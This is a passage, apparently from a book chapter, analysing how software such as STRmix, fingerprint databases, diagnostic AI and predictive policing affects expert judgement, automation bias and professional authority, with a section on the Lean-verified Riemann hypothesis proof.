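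### Choices made before anyone knows the suspect

The STRmix group's best defence of the 40-unit threshold is that a laboratory fixes it while validating its instrument, before knowing whose DNA it will examine. The threshold appears in a written procedure, applies to every suspect, and can be tested on samples from known contributors. Setting a threshold is a human judgement in either case, but an analyst who does it after seeing the suspect's profile can, even without meaning to, pick the one that gives the expected answer.

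Laboratories do take this work seriously. NYC OCME's *Internal Validation of STRmix v2.7 for Fusion 5C/3500xL Data* requires New York City's medical examiner's office to work out the program's settings before using it, and the office tested STRmix on known and mock samples before any casework. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* summarises a validation exercise that covered 2,825 mixtures in 31 laboratories and found consistent performance across different kits and instruments. Software can also let analysts wait before committing to a single interpretation. *First impressions matter*, a study of statistical reporting in fingerprint analysis, notes that older DNA statistics could be biased if an analyst settled on one interpretation of a mixture before calculating how rare it was.

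The Hillary case lacked these protections. In the first email to Buckleton, a prosecutor wrote that the victim was a 12-year-old boy, that the scrapings were the only physical evidence from the scene, and that the profile appeared consistent with the defendant's. Buckleton then had to choose settings that the laboratory would normally have fixed in advance. Nothing in the ruling suggests that the email influenced those choices, and the prosecution described them as conservative. But there was no earlier written decision that could rule out an influence.

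A judgement made in the background need not be biased, and many are better for having been made early. But a rule that works well on average can still mislead in a particular case. The STRmix group prefer a high threshold because they judge that mistaking noise for DNA usually does more harm than losing a few real peaks. On the plastic bag, 11 peaks fell between 25 and 40 units, and seven of them did not fit the defendant. If those peaks were real, most of the evidence the threshold discarded was in the defendant's favour.

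Thompson recommended rerunning such samples at several thresholds and reporting any large differences. The STRmix group rejected this, arguing that reruns on a case sample cannot reveal which answer is correct, that the court might receive 12 numbers, and that a laboratory with several ratios will be tempted to pick the one it likes, or at least be accused of doing so. The last point is a good argument against deciding to rerun a sample after seeing an unwelcome result. It is weaker against a laboratory that decides in advance to run every faint mixture at two thresholds and report both, since nobody would be choosing a threshold to suit the case. The court would still have to interpret two numbers, but it would know how much the result depended on the threshold.

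Some choices are also hard to fix in advance. The number of contributors depends on the sample. For the plastic bag, assuming three people instead of two reduced the ratio at 25 units from about 125,000 to 20. STRmix can allow for both possibilities and weight each by how well it explains the data, which gave a ratio of about 17,000. That is more defensible than picking one number, but someone still has to decide which numbers to allow and how plausible each was before the test. The choice of program comes even earlier. The defence lawyer whom Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues interviewed described prosecutors who "shopped around" among competing programs for the most helpful ratio, and validating each program separately does not prevent that.

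### When a computer checks every step

Mathematical proof is a harder test of the claim, because a proof checker has no threshold to set. Lean is a language in which people or programs can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came out of work with Claude, the AI developed by Alpöge's employer, Anthropic. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input, equals zero only at inputs whose real part is exactly one half, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

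The Lean and Mathlib communities record in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean. No referee could read that much. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and results already proved. Anyone who runs the same check should get the same answer. The check doesn't depend on who found the proof or what they hoped to show, so a mathematician who distrusts both Alpöge and Claude can still accept the result. Hillary's lawyers, by contrast, could not ignore who had chosen STRmix's settings, because the ratio depended on those settings.

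Lean's kernel cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The usual introduction to the zeta function defines it as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ..., which has a value only when the real part of s is greater than 1. Elsewhere, mathematicians extend the function by other means. In Lean, the standard expression for an infinite sum returns zero when the sum has no value. Someone who carelessly used the sum as the whole definition would get a function that equals zero at s = 3/4, for example. They could then "disprove" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines, and Lean would accept the proof even though it was about the wrong function.

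Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, avoids this by defining the extended function. It still has to give the function some value at s = 1, where the actual zeta function has none, so its statement of the hypothesis excludes that point. Someone has to read such definitions and agree that they capture the mathematical idea. People must also confirm that the proof adds no axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps. Lean can list both on request. They also need reason to trust the kernel itself, and a second, independently written checker can provide some.

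The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that separate computer checks confirmed the proof, its extension to a wider family of functions and a shorter, 76,000-line version.

Checking a proof in Lean still requires human judgement, but much less of it, and that judgement is easier to examine. The definitions that matter take up a tiny fraction of the proof, they are public, and any mathematician who knows Lean can dispute them. Forensic software has no agreed statement to prove. A check like Lean's could establish that STRmix carries out its calculation exactly as specified, but a laboratory would still have to decide whether a peak of 35 units is DNA or noise.

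## How software advice changes what experts conclude

The settings in STRmix affect the likelihood ratio it reports, which can in turn affect how the analyst sees the sample. A mixture that looked ambiguous may seem clear after the program returns a likelihood ratio of ten million. Psychologists have studied this kind of influence since the 1990s, mostly outside forensic science.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in research that grew out of aviation, where pilots relied on automated monitors and warnings. The bias can lead to two kinds of error. Pilots make an error of commission when they act on wrong output, for example by shutting down an engine because of a false fire warning although the temperature gauge is normal. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem, such as a fuel leak, because no warning sounded. Studies of aviation and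 monitoring tasks have found both, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*.

Neither error shows what the pilot was thinking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes an early description of automation bias as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". That fits a pilot who neglects to check the gauge. Another pilot may look, see that the gauge contradicts the warning, and decide to trust the warning anyway. That decision may even be sensible if the warning system has a much better record than the gauge.

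### Counting lost judgements

An expert who agrees with a program's wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. In a 2012 review, Kate Goddard and colleagues proposed isolating the mistakes caused by the advice by counting how often experts switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing it.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans alone and then reads them again with a program that is wrong about 20 of them.

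| Program's advice | Scans | Correct alone | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Right | 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 82 |

If the radiologist changed judgements only to match the advice, they gave up 6 of 16 correct judgements, or 37.5%. Those six judgements were on 30% of the scans with wrong advice and 6% of all scans. Studies differ in which of these percentages they report, so their rates can look further apart than they are.

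The radiologist's total still rose from 76 to 82, slightly above the program's own 80. A hospital that looked only at totals would see an improvement, but six patients received a wrong reading because of the program. The radiologist also ignored some good advice, correcting only 12 of the 20 mistakes that the program could have put right. A radiologist who followed the program only when it was right would have read 96 scans correctly.

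In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted how often 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, reversed their answers after seeing AI advice. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with estimates from a working AI program, which were accurate for about half the images and substantially wrong for the rest. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA sequencing.

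In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the program, the expert crossed the 25% line to agree with it. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. This rate corresponds to the radiologist's 6%, not the 37.5%. In many of the 560 assessments, the advice was good or the expert's first answer was already wrong, so experts who were right at first and then received wrong advice had a more than 7% chance of switching to a wrong answer.

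By this count, the program spoiled more answers than it corrected. Yet the experts' estimates moved closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Both results are possible because a slip from 27% to 24% can cross the threshold for testing, while a large improvement from 80% to 60% does not. Some of the 38 reversals may also have had nothing to do with the program. People seldom give exactly the same estimate twice, and no group judged the images twice without help.

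The experts had only ten seconds for each of half the images. They made 19 reversals in each condition, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure, compared with 19 points when they had more time.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the program's figure pulled the experts' estimates, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In their model, experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first answer and 0.44 to the program's. That is not obviously too much weight for the program, since research they cite puts the rational weight for good, independent advice at about one half. The harm arose because the experts had limited ability to tell good advice from bad, and they moved towards the program's figure even when this made their estimates worse.

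### A ranked list of fingerprints

A fingerprint database influences examiners without giving them a verdict. It compares a print from a crime scene with millions of stored prints and returns a list of candidates, most similar first. The examiner then decides whether any of them matches.

In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether the order of the candidate list affects examiners' decisions. They inserted prepared lists into the normal casework of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were in an experiment. The lists covered 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality, each with 10 or 20 candidates. The researchers put the true match at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom, or left it out. Different examiners received the same print with the match in different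 places. The examiners had to judge every candidate, even after finding a match, and made 55,200 comparisons in total.

The examiners made only 49 false identifications, but these clustered in the first two places on the list. In their full report of the experiment, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), Dror and Wertheim set aside 37 of them as possible clerical errors because the examiner had declared more than one match on the same list. The remaining 12 were also concentrated near the top. Some occurred even though the true match was further down the list.

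The top candidates usually also look most like the crime-scene print, so resemblance could explain the errors as well as rank does. Dror and Wertheim reply that an examiner guided by resemblance would have picked the true match where there was one, but an examiner could miss the match and then settle on the best look-alike. Their second experiment is better evidence on this point because they shuffled some of the lists. Its 31 false identifications again clustered near the top, and on the ten-candidate lists they were more common when the order was shuffled. However, the analysis of position combined shuffled and unshuffled lists.

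The evidence on missed matches is weaker than the 2012 article's abstract suggests. Examiners missed 502 of the 1,832 true matches, or 27%. The rate was about 26% at both the top and the bottom of the candidate list and somewhat higher in between, with no significant overall effect of position. Position mattered only in hasty comparisons, where examiners were more likely to miss a match lower down. They spent longest on the first candidate, so these misses look like a failure to check rather than a decision to override evidence.

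Software can also change how evidence looks to people without changing what they conclude. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 members of the American public to compare a robber's face with three candidates that a program had supposedly found. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score most similar to the robber's, at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest. But when they had to name the robber, they chose the three candidates about equally often. Most also did badly on a memory test about what they had seen, so many may have paid little attention to the scores.

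In Dror and Wertheim's account, a bias shifts the weight someone gives to the evidence, but it changes the conclusion only if that weight crosses the person's threshold for deciding. This is much more likely with a smudged fingerprint than with a clear one.

Errors that begin with a database search can have causes other than automation bias. In 2004 the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, as the source of a print linked to the Madrid train bombings. A search of tens of millions of prints is likely to find a stranger's print that looks similar. Dror and Wertheim argue that examiners who use such searches should therefore require more similarity before declaring a match. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* reports that the later review also blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

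### Advice to people who are unsure

Unlike fingerprint examiners, many participants in experiments on automation bias have no trained judgement to rely on. If they are guessing, they have good reason to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were no older than 25 and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

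In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice. In that half, the rates were 18.2% and 8.3% after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested, but the public switched about as often either way.

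Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. A person at that level loses very little by following an adviser. Adjusting for practice scores should have removed part of this advantage, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public had also taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

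Lack of knowledge probably mattered in a larger experiment too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand but gave them an AI label. Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures, and the others also had to correct them.

Bengio and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people correct AI less often when it takes extra effort. Participants who had to enter a correction did correct the AI less often, but they were no less accurate, at 68% against 66% for those who did not have to. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Bengio and colleagues also report that people with a favourable view of AI corrected it less. That finding is less certain, since fewer than half the participants had answered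 the questions about their attitudes.

Whether participants caught an error depended much more on the kind of error than on the extra work. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and 77% of those from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of those that broke a reporting rule. Some people presumably accepted the last kind because they did not understand the rule. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes people would have made without them. Three wrong suggestions at the start did not make participants noticeably more suspicious of the next seven, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth did not improve performance.

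Physicians also did worse with bad advice, although they know far more about diagnosis than online workers know about emissions accounting. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participants, who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the other group's suggestions. Under the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

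NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and that those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Physicians were randomly assigned to good or flawed advice, so the trial is stronger evidence of cause than the comparison between cadets and the public. It also suggests that a course on AI does not fully protect physicians from bad advice. But the trial had no group without AI advice, so the lower scores combine the harm done by the errors with the loss of the help the other group received. The scores also do not show how many correct diagnoses the physicians abandoned.

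Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but that may not reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A physician who has seen a program get a hundred cases right has less reason to check the next one. Total errors may still fall, but a larger share of those that remain could get past the person supposed to catch them.

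All these experiments gave people a recommendation, so they provide little evidence about omission. Kahn and colleagues could not test it because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied healthcare staff using systems that withhold some of their predictions. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall. It also increased false negatives, in which staff miss something that is there, so the absence of a prediction can evidently mislead people too.

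### Specialists and the advice they refuse

Researchers often test automation bias on people who have no stake in the task. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, to make judgements outside their experience, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies tested specialists on something close to their normal work and found much weaker evidence of automation bias. The four studies that found no automation bias also used specialists on familiar tasks.

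The survey's count is rough, since one study appears twice among the nine, and a dozen or so studies cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effects of motivation or difficulty. Many of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict an uncertain future, which is harder than judging a present fact. Still, the pattern fits the better experiments on specialists. The fingerprint examiners made very few false identifications, and the program rarely moved the pathologists across the 25% line. More experienced pathologists relied on it less. The pathologists' 38 spoiled answers show that specialists are not immune to automation bias, but it would be a mistake to apply the rates for online workers to them.

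Specialists can also trust a program too little, which is known as algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues summarise a 2015 study by Dietvorst and others in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes turned against it, even though it did better than humans overall. People seem to forgive humans more readily for such mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and acted on their own wrong judgement.

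Kahn and colleagues' experiment is less helpful on this point. They report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But the advice was correct in only about half the rounds, so people would have had to reject correct advice about nine times in ten. More likely, the 45% includes people who had already given the correct answer, and so agreed with the advice rather than being averse to it.

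Other research has found people more willing to take advice from an algorithm than from a person. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice. In one study, general practitioners who estimated cancer risk with an AI system moved 54% of the way towards its advice. Whether experts trust software too much or too little seems to depend on the task, their confidence and whether they have recently seen the software fail.

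In many fields, aversion to software advice could do more harm than over-reliance on it. In nearly all the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, formulas did at least as well as experts. Where that holds, an expert who often overrules the formula will usually make more mistakes than one who follows it too readily. The balance changes if the expert has information that the formula lacks, or if the formula's rare mistakes are much worse than the expert's.

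### Skill after months of assistance

Working with a program may also change how well experts perform without it. A 2025 study examined doctors who perform colonoscopies, which use a camera to check the bowel for tumours and other growths. Bengio and colleagues report that three months after AI support was introduced, the doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

This is evidence about skill rather than automation bias, because the doctors had no advice to follow. They may have become less practised at searching the image, or less attentive when nothing prompted them. Because the comparison is between results before and after AI arrived, other changes in the same period, such as a different mix of patients, could also explain the difference. Bengio and colleagues also cite a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about critical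 thinking, but people who dislike the effort of critical thinking may use AI more. Bengio and colleagues consider the research too young for firm conclusions.

If the loss of skill is real, it would also distort the usual measure of automation bias, which is the share of correct judgements lost after bad advice. If, after a year with the program, the radiologist could read only 12 of the 20 badly advised scans correctly alone, instead of 16, and still got 10 right after advice, that share would fall from 6 in 16 to 2 in 12. The radiologist would appear to have become more independent, although the only change was that they read scans less accurately alone.

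### Deference without an answer key

Researchers can call a change of mind a mistake only if they know the correct answer. Dror and colleagues knew which fingerprints matched, and the researchers in Pakistan knew which suggestions they had altered. In the pathology experiment, the standard itself depended partly on expert judgement, because the correct percentages came from annotations that at least one other pathologist had checked.

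In casework, a DNA laboratory rarely has an independent way to check whether a conclusion is correct. An analyst may doubt that a suspect contributed to a faint mixture, then see a likelihood ratio of a million and decide to trust the program. This corrects a mistake if the suspect's DNA is in the sample, but otherwise the analyst has given up a correct judgement. The case file would look the same either way, and a conviction would not show which had happened, because the DNA result may have helped to produce it.

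This problem arose with both programs in the federal drug case. An analyst who accepted either program's ratio for the plastic bag would have deferred to software, but nobody established whose DNA was on the bag.

Tests on samples of known origin can show whether deferring to a program is a good policy on average. If STRmix is right more often than analysts on a certain kind of mixture, analysts should usually follow it on that kind, even though doing so will sometimes lead them to a wrong conclusion. But the case for deferring is weakest for faint, unusual samples that resemble few of those tested, which are also the samples analysts most need help with.

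A laboratory could count how often its analysts change their conclusions after seeing the program's output. A high count might mean that they trust it too much, or that it catches many of their mistakes. To tell which, the laboratory would have to test them on samples whose contributors it already knew.

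## Who gains and who loses standing in other professions

Experiments on automation bias record how experts respond to a piece of advice, but they end long before anyone's job changes. Researchers have spent months observing people at work to find out who has authority after new technology arrives. Most of these studies cover only one or two organisations, so they are more useful for explaining how authority can shift than for estimating how often it does.

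### One technology, two hospitals

In the classic study of this kind, published in 1986, Stephen Barley watched two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, begin to use CT scanners. The scanners combined X-rays into cross-sectional images of the body but gave no advice. According to *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004), he followed radiologists, the doctors who interpret images, and technologists, who run the equipment, before the scanners arrived and for nearly nine months afterwards. Someone now had to master the computer and decide how to carry out each scan, and this work did not clearly belong to either group.

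Suburban hired a radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, and transferred in two technologists who did not. Within three weeks, the radiologist was giving the technologists more discretion, and they were solving problems together. Then five radiologists with no CT experience began taking turns in the scanning area. They asked the technologists what the scans showed, though radiologists were supposed to know this themselves, and the technologists taught them while trying to hide that they were teaching. Some of the radiologists blamed technologists for faults in the equipment. Anxious about making a serious mistake, the radiologists withdrew to their office, and the technologists took over the routine decisions about scanning.

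Urban began with two radiologists who knew about CT and eight technologists who had worked only with other kinds of imaging. The doctors gave orders without reasons, sometimes contradicted themselves and often took over the controls. The technologists saw no method in the orders, so they kept asking what to do next. The doctors concluded that the technologists were not trying to learn. In the fifth week the doctors stayed away to encourage independence, but the technologists followed them to their office with questions. Later, Urban moved out the four technologists the doctors rated lowest. It also brought in radiologists new to CT, as Suburban had. These doctors asked for help openly and stayed in the room. The technologists gained some discretion, but much less than at Suburban.

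The two hospitals introduced the same technology and made a similar staffing change, so the machine alone cannot explain the difference. Barley suggested that the balance of expertise between doctors and technologists mattered. Black and colleagues turned his account into a computer simulation, in which a hospital benefits soonest from a scanner if the two groups are about equally skilled at running it. They based the simulation on these two hospitals, so it shows that Barley's explanation is coherent but does not test it on new cases.

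Even at Suburban, the technologists gained authority only over how to scan. Doctors still made the diagnoses.

### A second opinion without reasons

Later software produced diagnostic assessments. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three departments of a large American teaching hospital that used such tools. They spent more than 500 hours there over ten months from January 2019. They watched 40 radiologists, documented over 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews.

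One department looked for lung cancer and another for breast cancer. The third estimated children's bone age by comparing hand X-rays with standard images, to check whether the children were developing normally. In all three, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result. That result usually differed from their opinion and never came with an explanation.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
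|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool displayed | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes marking areas it classed as malignant | An age in years and months |
| What radiologists could check | Fine CT slices, adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Mammograms, earlier images, patient records | One X-ray and a textbook of standard images |
| What they usually did | Investigated each mark and often revised their opinion | Glanced at the marks and dismissed them | Looked again and kept their own answer |

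The lung radiologists investigated when their reading differed from the tool's. One was puzzled to see three marks on places he had not flagged. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another put a case aside and telephoned a technician when the tool's results failed to load. Lebovitz and colleagues call this checking "AI interrogation practices". It took extra time but made the radiologists more confident, even when they overruled the tool.

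Breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Their tool marked so much tissue they considered harmless that most saw it as one more chore. The bone-age specialists had welcomed their tool, but their textbook gave ages in one-year steps, and they could not say what would make a hand 11 years and 8 months old. One said that if anybody asked how she knew, she would have no answer. The hospital had not installed available software that could highlight which parts of the X-ray had influenced the tool.

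Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more willing to question a tool if they have time, rich images to check it against, and a sense that it detects things they miss. The lung department was better placed than the others on most of these counts, so a study of one hospital cannot show which of them mattered. The lung tool may also have been more useful than the other two. Published studies rated all three about as accurate as radiologists, but Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term patient outcomes to show whether the tool or the doctor was right when they disagreed. Without those outcomes, the breast radiologists' behaviour cannot confidently be called algorithm aversion, because they may have been right to ignore the tool's marks.

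No radiologist lost authority in any of the departments, and no new occupation appeared. Most of the doctors Lebovitz and colleagues describe ignored the tool's results and decided alone, as they had before. The researchers argue that using a tool without questioning it is almost automation. That would be true of a doctor who accepted every result, but it doesn't describe most of these doctors.

RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) reports on an editorial in which the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar call for a clear division of tasks between AI and radiologists. Rajpurkar describes the field as still "stuck between distrust and dependence". Dividing the tasks could end the double reading that annoyed the breast radiologists. Depending on how a hospital divided them, it could also take the final decision on some images away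 from doctors, which none of the tools in the three departments did.

### The officers who interpreted the map

When the Dutch police adopted a crime prediction program, people other than its developers and intended users gained the most. The force introduced the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) in 2013 to predict where and when burglaries and other common crimes were likely. The program divides the country into squares 125 metres across, estimates each square's risk from three years of crime records and facts about the residents, and colours the riskiest squares on a map. Police leaders hoped it would replace "gut feeling" in deciding where to patrol.

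*Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) covers the first 23 months of fieldwork in a large Dutch city. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022) covers all 31 months, with 565 hours of observation in the intelligence department and 33 formal interviews. Both studies focus on staff whose job had been to look things up in police databases. Colleagues saw the job as a "shelter for police officers with back problems or illnesses". When the force introduced CAS, it renamed these staff intelligence officers and asked them to explain the system's predictions to the rest of the police.

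At first the intelligence officers passed every prediction on to the police managers. They clicked through 168 combinations of crime type and time slot to produce each weekly list, which the managers found too long to use. The officers then asked the data scientists why a particular square had turned red. The data scientists listed the variables but could not say which ones had produced a given prediction.

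The officers looked for reasons in the police records instead. They wondered, for example, why CAS so often predicted burglaries in the morning. Someone who leaves for work at eight and finds a broken window at six in the evening can report only that the burglary happened between those times. The officers concluded that CAS counted such burglaries as happening at eight. When they suggested another method, the data scientists replied that their own was the only scientifically proven one.

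The intelligence officers learned from talking to patrol officers and managers that the police wanted a few concrete instructions. They cut the average list from 28 time slots to five and from 56 locations to two. They dropped predictions that made no sense to them and added the names of possible suspects. Two of them once chose unfamiliar locations over the usual ones because they thought patrols would get bored with the same places.

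Eventually the intelligence officers had the local IT desk build a spreadsheet tool that analysed past crimes in ways they could follow. They based their advice on it and consulted CAS, if at all, to confirm what they already thought. The managers did not know this. The head of the intelligence department told staff to "keep these choices away from police management". Managers wanted a clear recommendation and had shown no interest in where it came from. By then the officers had a regular place at management meetings, and managers usually followed their advice.

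The neighbourhood officers lost influence. They had drawn up the weekly list of tasks for patrols in their areas, but managers came to regard those lists as messy and took over the job, relying mainly on the intelligence officers for information. Patrol officers also began to doubt local knowledge. One told Waardenburg and colleagues that a neighbourhood officer was "somehow subjective" and might have an agenda that the data did not support.

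At one briefing, several officers objected that a suspect on the screen was too serious a criminal to watch for nuisance. The commander replied that the name came from the intelligence department, so there must be a good reason for it. In fact, an intelligence officer had searched the databases for someone who fitted the prediction and added the name by hand.

Much of what the patrol officers deferred to was the intelligence officers' judgement, although this looks like automation bias because the patrols set aside what they knew in favour of a supposedly computed result. An experimenter who recorded only the prediction and the patrol's response would blame the program for both. The intelligence officers' judgement was in the background, and it carried more weight because the patrols took it for the output of a program too complex for them to question.

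Nobody compared the officers' recommendations with what CAS would have recommended unaided, so it is unknown whether the officers' judgement was any good. During the fieldwork the police station won a national award for reducing burglaries by 47% in a year, and the managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. But the predictions they received had been heavily edited, and burglars may have turned to other crimes for unrelated reasons.

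### Scores that courts kept at a distance

Risk scores in criminal courts changed little about how legal professionals worked or how much authority they had. Angèle Christin interviewed and observed people in courts that used algorithms to estimate a defendant's risk. Her 2017 study, as summarised by Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues, found three ways of resisting the scores. Some people used them as little as they could. Others gamed them, for instance by adjusting what they entered to suit a decision they had already made, and some criticised them openly.

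Gaming a score can look just like the repair DNA analysts perform when they adjust STRmix's settings. The analyst who changed the starting proportions believed STRmix had missed something visible in the sample, while a court official may simply want a score that causes no trouble. A file that records only the final score would not show the reason for the change.

The courts still benefited from the scores. Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues note that simply having an algorithm made the proceedings appear objective and rational. A defendant could therefore believe that a formula had shaped a decision when the judge had barely looked at it. This is the reverse of the usual worry about hidden algorithms, but the decision is just as hard to challenge, because the defence may spend its effort contesting the formula rather than the judge's own reasoning.

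### Fingerprint examiners and the New Jersey hearing

Fingerprint examiners have long used databases to find candidates, and the order of the candidate list can influence them. But most examiners have resisted programs that calculate the strength of a match. Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, describe reactions ranging from passive scepticism to opposition. They attribute this partly to a belief that a laboratory must choose between the examiner and the algorithm. Some reformers encouraged that belief. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the US president recommended methods that either a machine or an examiner using "little or no judgment" could carry out.

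Swofford and Champod looked to medicine for an explanation, because doctors had resisted statistical methods for decades. Grove and Meehl listed possible motives, including fear of unemployment and dislike of computers that compete with human minds, but thought poor scientific education mattered most. Swofford and Champod are more sympathetic. They point out that Gordon Guyatt first promoted treatment based on research evidence as "scientific medicine", and colleagues resented the implication that they had been unscientific. It still met resistance after it was renamed evidence-based medicine, but nearly every medical school came to teach it over the next two decades. Its supporters also accepted that doctors need their own judgement for patients unlike those in the studies.

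One proposal for forensic science would introduce algorithms gradually, across six levels of automation. At level 0, the examiner works without an algorithm. At levels 1 and 2, the examiner forms an opinion first and then uses the algorithm as a check, which has more influence at level 2. From level 3, the algorithm is the main basis for the conclusion, and the examiner's role shrinks until the algorithm determines the result at level 5. The scale applies only to validated methods, and laboratories would need training, written procedures and plans for continued monitoring before adopting one.

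The step from level 2 to level 3 affects authority most, because from level 3 on the examiner no longer supplies the main reason for the conclusion. A laboratory that reports a STRmix ratio has arguably taken that step. The hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied had not, since its radiologists always formed an opinion first. Its breast department also shows that a check at the lower levels can run on every case for years and change almost nothing.

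Fingerprint examiners could refuse to use algorithms as long as courts accepted their testimony without them. That acceptance is now in question in New Jersey. French Lee was convicted of two burglaries at a pizza shop, and a fingerprint comparison was the only evidence linking him to them. The trial judge admitted it without a hearing, largely because courts had accepted fingerprints for more than 100 years. An appeals court disagreed in April 2025, and on 29 June 2026, in State v. Lee, the state's Supreme Court unanimously ordered a hearing on whether fingerprint evidence is reliable.

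The defence and its supporters raised several concerns, according to Pease, Strauss and Goff, lawyers whose firm represented the Innocence Project in the case. They questioned whether different examiners would reach the same conclusion, and pointed to the lack of objective measures or uniform guidelines for declaring a match and to recently identified error rates. A retired judge, Carmen Messano, will conduct the hearing and consider whether the evidence used against Lee meets the state's current standard. If it does, Messano must also consider whether courts should limit such testimony or give jurors new instructions.

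The court decided that fingerprint evidence could not avoid the question of its reliability just because it had been accepted for a century. Pease and colleagues call the decision a landmark, but the court did not find the evidence unreliable. Even so, the hearing could do more to bring algorithms into the field than years of academic argument have. If courts start asking for objective measures, examiners who have none will have a strong reason to adopt them, much as British examiners adopted the 16-point rule when they faced closer scrutiny.

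### New instruments for firearms examiners

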